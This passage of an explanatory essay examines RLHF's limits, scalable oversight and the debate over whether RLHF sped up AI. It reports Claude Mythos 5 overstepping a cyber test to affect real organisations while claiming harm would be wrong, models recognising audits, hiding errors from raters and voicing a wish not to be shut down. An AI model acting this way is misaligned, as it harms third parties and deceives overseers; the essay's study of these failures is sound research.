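Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for the tendency towards longer answers did not help and may have made overoptimisation worse. How the damage from overoptimisation depends on the number of comparisons is still unsettled. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for it, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats accurate laws as a future goal.

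### Behaving well only in training

A policy can also go wrong even when every reward it received was correct. It is rewarded only for what it does in the situations that come up in training, and two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in those situations. Langosco and colleagues, whose 2022 work the survey cites, trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Human raters would have had no reason to mark the agent down during training, because going right and getting the coin looked the same.

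In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. It could give the answer a rater would want and still act against it. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Labs now train such models with many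 kinds of reward, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but a rater who saw only the answers would have missed the problem.

Casper and colleagues want companies to tell the public or auditors how they chose and trained their raters, what feedback they collected, how they handled disagreement, and how they tested the reward model and the policy. They also ask for reports on audits and expected failures, and for plans to monitor and correct the system after release.

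### Recursive reward modelling

Five years before the survey, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed addressing the limits of human judgement by training AI assistants, also with reward models, to help people judge. A person first trains an assistant, $A_1$, on work that the person can judge alone. $A_1$ then helps the person evaluate a harder task, and this feedback trains $A_2$, which helps to train $A_3$, and so on. People still give the feedback at every stage, but the assistants do more and more of the checking.

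One example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Comparing drafts would be very slow if someone had to read every book in full. AI assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people can do these smaller jobs, so they can also judge whether an assistant does them well. But the set of checks has to be complete, because if no assistant looks for plagiarism, the novel-writing AI may learn to copy.

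The plan assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this with problems in computer science such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a route, but checking a proposed one is quick.

They conceded that a yes-or-no answer may be no easier to check than to produce, but they expected checking to be easier when the system also explains its answer. The experiment by Wen and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because their question-answering model explained its choices and the explanations misled people.

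Errors may compound from one stage to the next. If each of ten stages kept 95% of what the person wanted, and the losses multiplied, about 60% would be left. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question and hope that several assistants working together, or assistants trained to look for mistakes, would catch errors before they spread. Casper and colleagues doubt that AI feedback can ever be a complete solution, because someone first has to make sure the AI giving it is aligned. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

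### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Leike pursued the idea at OpenAI. The experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in summaries comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike. They also trained a model to critique summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws.

In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, which could then work on aligning more capable systems. People would still have to judge the quality of the system's research.

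McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, again including Leike, tested AI help with reviewing code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

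These results are encouraging for a single round of judging. Neither experiment included the longer chain, in which each assistant helps train the next, so the results don't show whether errors would compound.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, where he continued this research. His January 2026 assessment, *Alignment is not solved*, is more optimistic than its title suggests. Anthropic tests its models with automated audits, in which one AI system sets up situations that might lead the model to misbehave and another judges its behavior. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still.

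Simple changes had worked well. To stop models from misbehaving as agents, for instance, Anthropic added some example answers, RL tasks and synthetic data for the reward model. In its tests, this misbehaviour fell to almost zero.

The scalable-oversight work went less well. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear test of success, and made little progress. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their methods had little to improve. Leike still considers aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem. The simple fixes depend on people reading and understanding what a model writes, so they will stop working when people can't understand the model's actions.

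Leike hopes that an AI researcher of roughly human ability can solve the remaining problems while people can still follow its work. He argues that much alignment research already has measurable results, and that people can filter and repeat the rest. One reader replied that copies of the same model would share the same blind spots, with nobody independent to correct them. This resembles the old worry about recursive reward modelling, and human checking answers it only if people notice the subtle errors.

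Audits have also become harder to trust, because if a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Leike thought test recognition had played a fairly minor role. When Anthropic removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, the finished model was less suspicious and better aligned.

But that was in 2025, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a worsening trend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

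A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether its behaviour changes. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, researchers' tools for reading the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell how well a good audit score reflects the model's behaviour outside the audit.

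## Did RLHF speed up AI, and was it worth it?

Christiano and his colleagues built RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge. Nobody has finished the later steps, but the first one helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users two months after launch. Critics call this a capabilities externality, a side effect by which safety research makes AI more powerful or brings powerful AI sooner. How much it matters depends on the work's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

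### Christiano's defence

Christiano answered the critics in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He mainly argued that researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building it and studying what goes wrong than by guessing in advance. He added that it is hard to interest anyone in fixing a speculative failure of RLHF if nobody has implemented it and current models misbehave in simpler ways. He also thought a lot of earlier alignment research mattered only if human feedback was too expensive, so showing that it was affordable helped people choose better problems.

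Debate and recursive reward modelling also require learning a reward from an expensive judge, so they reuse parts of RLHF. Other safety researchers wanted a baseline, because nobody can tell whether a cleverer scheme beats plain human feedback until plain human feedback works. Some also hoped to move AI companies away from rewards that are easy to automate.

Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, since imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have built it once it became commercially important. He expected safety researchers to speed up AI only a little by accident, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

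### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's release. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave much finer control over this than written examples could. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, both of which he considered less careful than the leading AI labs. He expected regulation to be much harder with both companies committed to AI.

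Habryka also doubted that RLHF was inevitable. He said that no capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF pipeline between the launches of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put that gap at one and a half years, but it was nearly two and a half, which strengthens his argument.

Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. He recalled being told that the research was valuable because it might not happen otherwise, and was now hearing that its side effects didn't count because it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to build RLHF and had only argued for building it early. Habryka acknowledged that he might be misremembering the details.

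### Putting numbers on it

Both men offered figures, all of them guesses:

| Who | What the guess measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion, out of $200–500 billion a year |
| Habryka | How much closer ChatGPT brought powerful AI | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | At least half |
| Christiano | How much closer the ChatGPT release brought powerful AI | 1–4 weeks |
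| Christiano | How much closer his own work of 2017–2020 brought it | A few days |

Habryka defended the $10 billion estimate by guessing that AI investment varies by about half from year to year and that new products account for half of that variation. That gives $50–125 billion, of which ChatGPT would need to explain 8–20%. Christiano at first thought this was far too high, because so many other events were similarly important that their effects would add up to more than the total. He later noticed that independent effects partly cancel, since some raise investment and others lower it. A hundred independent effects of $10 billion each produce a typical swing of $\sqrt{100} \times 10$, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion.

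Another reader thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If the total were smaller, the same $10 billion would matter more, although ChatGPT's contribution might also be smaller.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he accepted an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would hasten powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into trying to build general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka added some more for the small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically.

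The estimates of ChatGPT's effect differ by a factor of about five, comparing the middle of each range. Christiano's "few days" is a separate estimate of how much his own work sped up AI, including early language-model training as well as RLHF. It leaves out everyone else who developed the method or turned it into a product. He guessed that he had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over four years, and 0.3% of that period is about four days.

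Habryka's guesses, combined, imply that RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano gave no such figure for RLHF itself, but he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good dialogues, so RLHF would account for only a small part of his estimate of one to four weeks. He also thought it misleading to treat the $10 billion as extra money, because ChatGPT mostly brought forward investment that would have come once people noticed how good language models were, by the time of GPT-4 at the latest.

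### Would supervised training have been enough?

RLHF did better in OpenAI's own test, but the model trained with RL had also learned from more human judgements on more relevant prompts. Christiano pointed instead to two later OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate high-quality answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. He had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement.

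One objection is that such comparisons use ordinary tasks, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst things hostile users can get out of it. RLHF might prevent many bad answers even if it adds little to the quality of good ones. Also, if people's ratings helped select the answers that text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate, the model doesn't show how well a company could do without human feedback.

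Comparing text-davinci-002 with ChatGPT is even less conclusive. One user got poor results from small Turing tests on the older model, then found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on conversations, and it seemed to retain more of what a user had typed. Its free access and simple chat window probably contributed a lot to its popularity.

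In early 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for aggressive replies. Habryka saw it as a test of supervised training without RLHF, which outsiders guessed Microsoft had used, and thought the result was not commercially viable. But besides the uncertainty about how Microsoft trained it, Sydney may have been a poor example of supervised training. It repeated itself much more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. It also read web pages, and some users planted text online to steer it. Habryka accepted that bad data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT.

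Schulman's opinion is probably the best informed. Besides his estimate that repeated supervised training could have come close to ChatGPT, he told Patel that another model OpenAI had trained with RL, released a little earlier, would also have come fairly close if someone had given it a chat interface. That model wrote well but was worse at sticking to facts and recognising its own limits. His account suggests that RLHF saved OpenAI time and effort in building a usable chatbot but was not indispensable, and that RLHF without the chat format and its accompanying data would not have produced quite the same product.

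### Inevitable, but when?

In an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said that his contribution was mostly to make RLHF happen sooner. He thought the idea was so natural that someone would have built it eventually. Building it sooner can still matter, but it brings forward the harms as well as the benefits. If RLHF arrived two years early, safety researchers gained two years to work on the next problem, and companies gained two years to make money from it. The speedup was worth it only if safety researchers got more out of the head start than companies did.

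Christiano thought it would, because his team did the work before RLHF mattered much commercially. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well even with GPT-3. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into smaller ones, to show interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that work at a smaller scale. He found this the most convincing argument against the value of his work, and it seems to remove much of the benefit of starting early.

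Christiano's main evidence that others would have built RLHF was Schulman, an RL specialist. He believed Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman has since told Patel that GPT-3 did make him change direction. He also recalled that Google already had chatbots, though they were better at playing a character for fun than at helping someone with their code.

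Google may also have had something more useful. Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind engineer who now leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said in 2026 that a project called LMChat was essentially ChatGPT a year early. According to Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*, he said that Google was too nervous to release it and barred DeepMind from launching products that might hurt its business. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had a first version of Claude just before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic held it back for about six months, partly because it was unsure about safety and partly to avoid starting a race.

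These accounts suggest that by 2022 the main step left for a company was deciding to release such a chatbot, and that OpenAI's decision to do so mattered a great deal. They are weaker evidence that RLHF itself was inevitable. Sottiaux's account doesn't make clear how DeepMind trained LMChat, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI was independent of the original work, since people who wrote the 2017 paper had worked at both.

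In a December 2025 interview, summarised in *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, Schulman said that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This can support either side. If a few people had the means that early, others were likely to work out how before long, and no single method was essential. But nobody did it then, evidently because the field lacked the knowledge for years, so the people who supplied that knowledge may have changed the timing considerably. "Full hindsight" also includes everything researchers later learned about pretraining and data, so his remark doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

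### Building the language models

Christiano thought a stronger charge against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped train the language models in the first place. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into large language models, well before ChatGPT helped persuade Google's leadership to do the same.

However, this charge is hard to separate from RLHF. In a later conversation with Anthropic's other founders, Amodei said the whole reason for scaling up the models was that smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF. A colleague added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take its concerns seriously. If Amodei remembers his reasons correctly, RLHF also deserves some of the blame, or credit, for GPT-3. None of the guesses in the table includes this.

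OpenAI had other reasons besides RLHF for building larger models. Radford had developed GPT-1 independently of alignment work, Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to make the biggest bet possible. Some critics still think OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that its safety researchers removed most of the obstacles. That is also a guess, and it covers the whole company rather than RLHF alone, but it shows how much larger the externality could be if it includes language-model training.

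### Does a delay help?

Christiano also questioned how much anyone would have gained by holding RLHF back. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer while the underlying models kept improving. When they noticed, investment would have risen faster and from a lower starting point. This is the overhang argument, which holds that delay makes later progress more abrupt. Christiano would rather see the first AI capable of transforming society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because the lower price would leave more room for spending to rise suddenly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he placed less value on extra years with weak models.

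In October 2023 he gave Patel a rough estimate of the effect. If AI development slowed by a year, he said, researchers would later make up half to two-thirds of that time by catching up on the easy improvements, leaving a delay of four to six months. He now thought that faster progress was bad on balance, and that a pause would be good even if researchers later made up some of the time. But he thought a pause would do more harm than good if companies kept making chips and building data centres during it.

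The main benefit to weigh against this was public alarm. Christiano was glad that governments had started discussing AI policy and thought the world was preparing much faster than before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had not alarmed people, GPT-4 or its successor might have, leaving less time before AI became dangerous. Even so, he guessed that the publicity had done slightly more harm than good. Habryka was less hopeful about regulation because the publicity had also drawn in Google and Microsoft. Another reader thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

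Christiano still considered alignment research worthwhile overall, because he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He added that if slower progress were good only because it left more time for alignment, alignment research could never do net harm by speeding up AI. That seems too strong for individual projects, because one that brings powerful AI a month closer also takes a month away from every other alignment project, and it may contribute less than they would have in that month. He also acknowledged that reliably obedient AI would let an authoritarian ruler govern with the cooperation of far fewer people.

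### Does RLHF hide the problem?

Another criticism is that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad but leaves behaviour that only looks good, so developers see fewer warning signs and may feel safer than they should. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have weak judges train a model and then use stronger judges to find what the weak ones missed. Wen and colleagues later did something close to the second with their hurried raters. Their results support both sides, since ordinary training taught the models to hide errors, and the researchers could measure this because they had used RLHF.

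Christiano also doubted that companies without RLHF would look for deeper solutions. He expected them to patch the visible problems in cruder ways, or to adopt RLHF later. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about false confidence, because customers and politicians mostly see a polite chatbot, even if researchers can look for hidden failures.

Some critics went further, arguing that RLHF makes models more dangerous than plain text predictors by pushing them to act like characters with goals of their own. They pointed to Anthropic's finding that models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down. But the same research found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. Another popular example of RLHF distorting a model turned out to come from text-davinci-002, which had received only supervised training. Christiano did accept that RLHF carries one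 distinctive danger, since a model trained to win high ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

### Can safety make AI more capable?

An "alignment tax" is the extra cost of building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this cost can be negative, with RLHF as the main example. The leading AI companies all adopted RLHF, probably because it made their models more useful and not because they feared catastrophe, and their models became less toxic as a result. If powerful AI is coming anyway, safety methods that companies want for commercial reasons are more likely to be used.

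The essay also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work. The survey shows that Habryka's general worry does not lead most of the field to reject dual-purpose research, but it does not measure how much RLHF sped up AI.

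Evidence is mixed on whether RLHF makes models less capable, a loss known as the alignment tax. Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF made large models more capable, but that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. One reader also objected that raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that a company could train for helpfulness alone. The resulting model might be more capable still, at least for users who dislike refusals, which would mean that training for harmlessness does reduce capability.

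Another reader pointed out that making current AI more useful is different from making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. RLHF has clearly made current AI more useful, but whether it has made safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI depends on the methods that were supposed to follow it. The less time RLHF's commercial value leaves to develop those methods, the weaker the case for a negative alignment tax.
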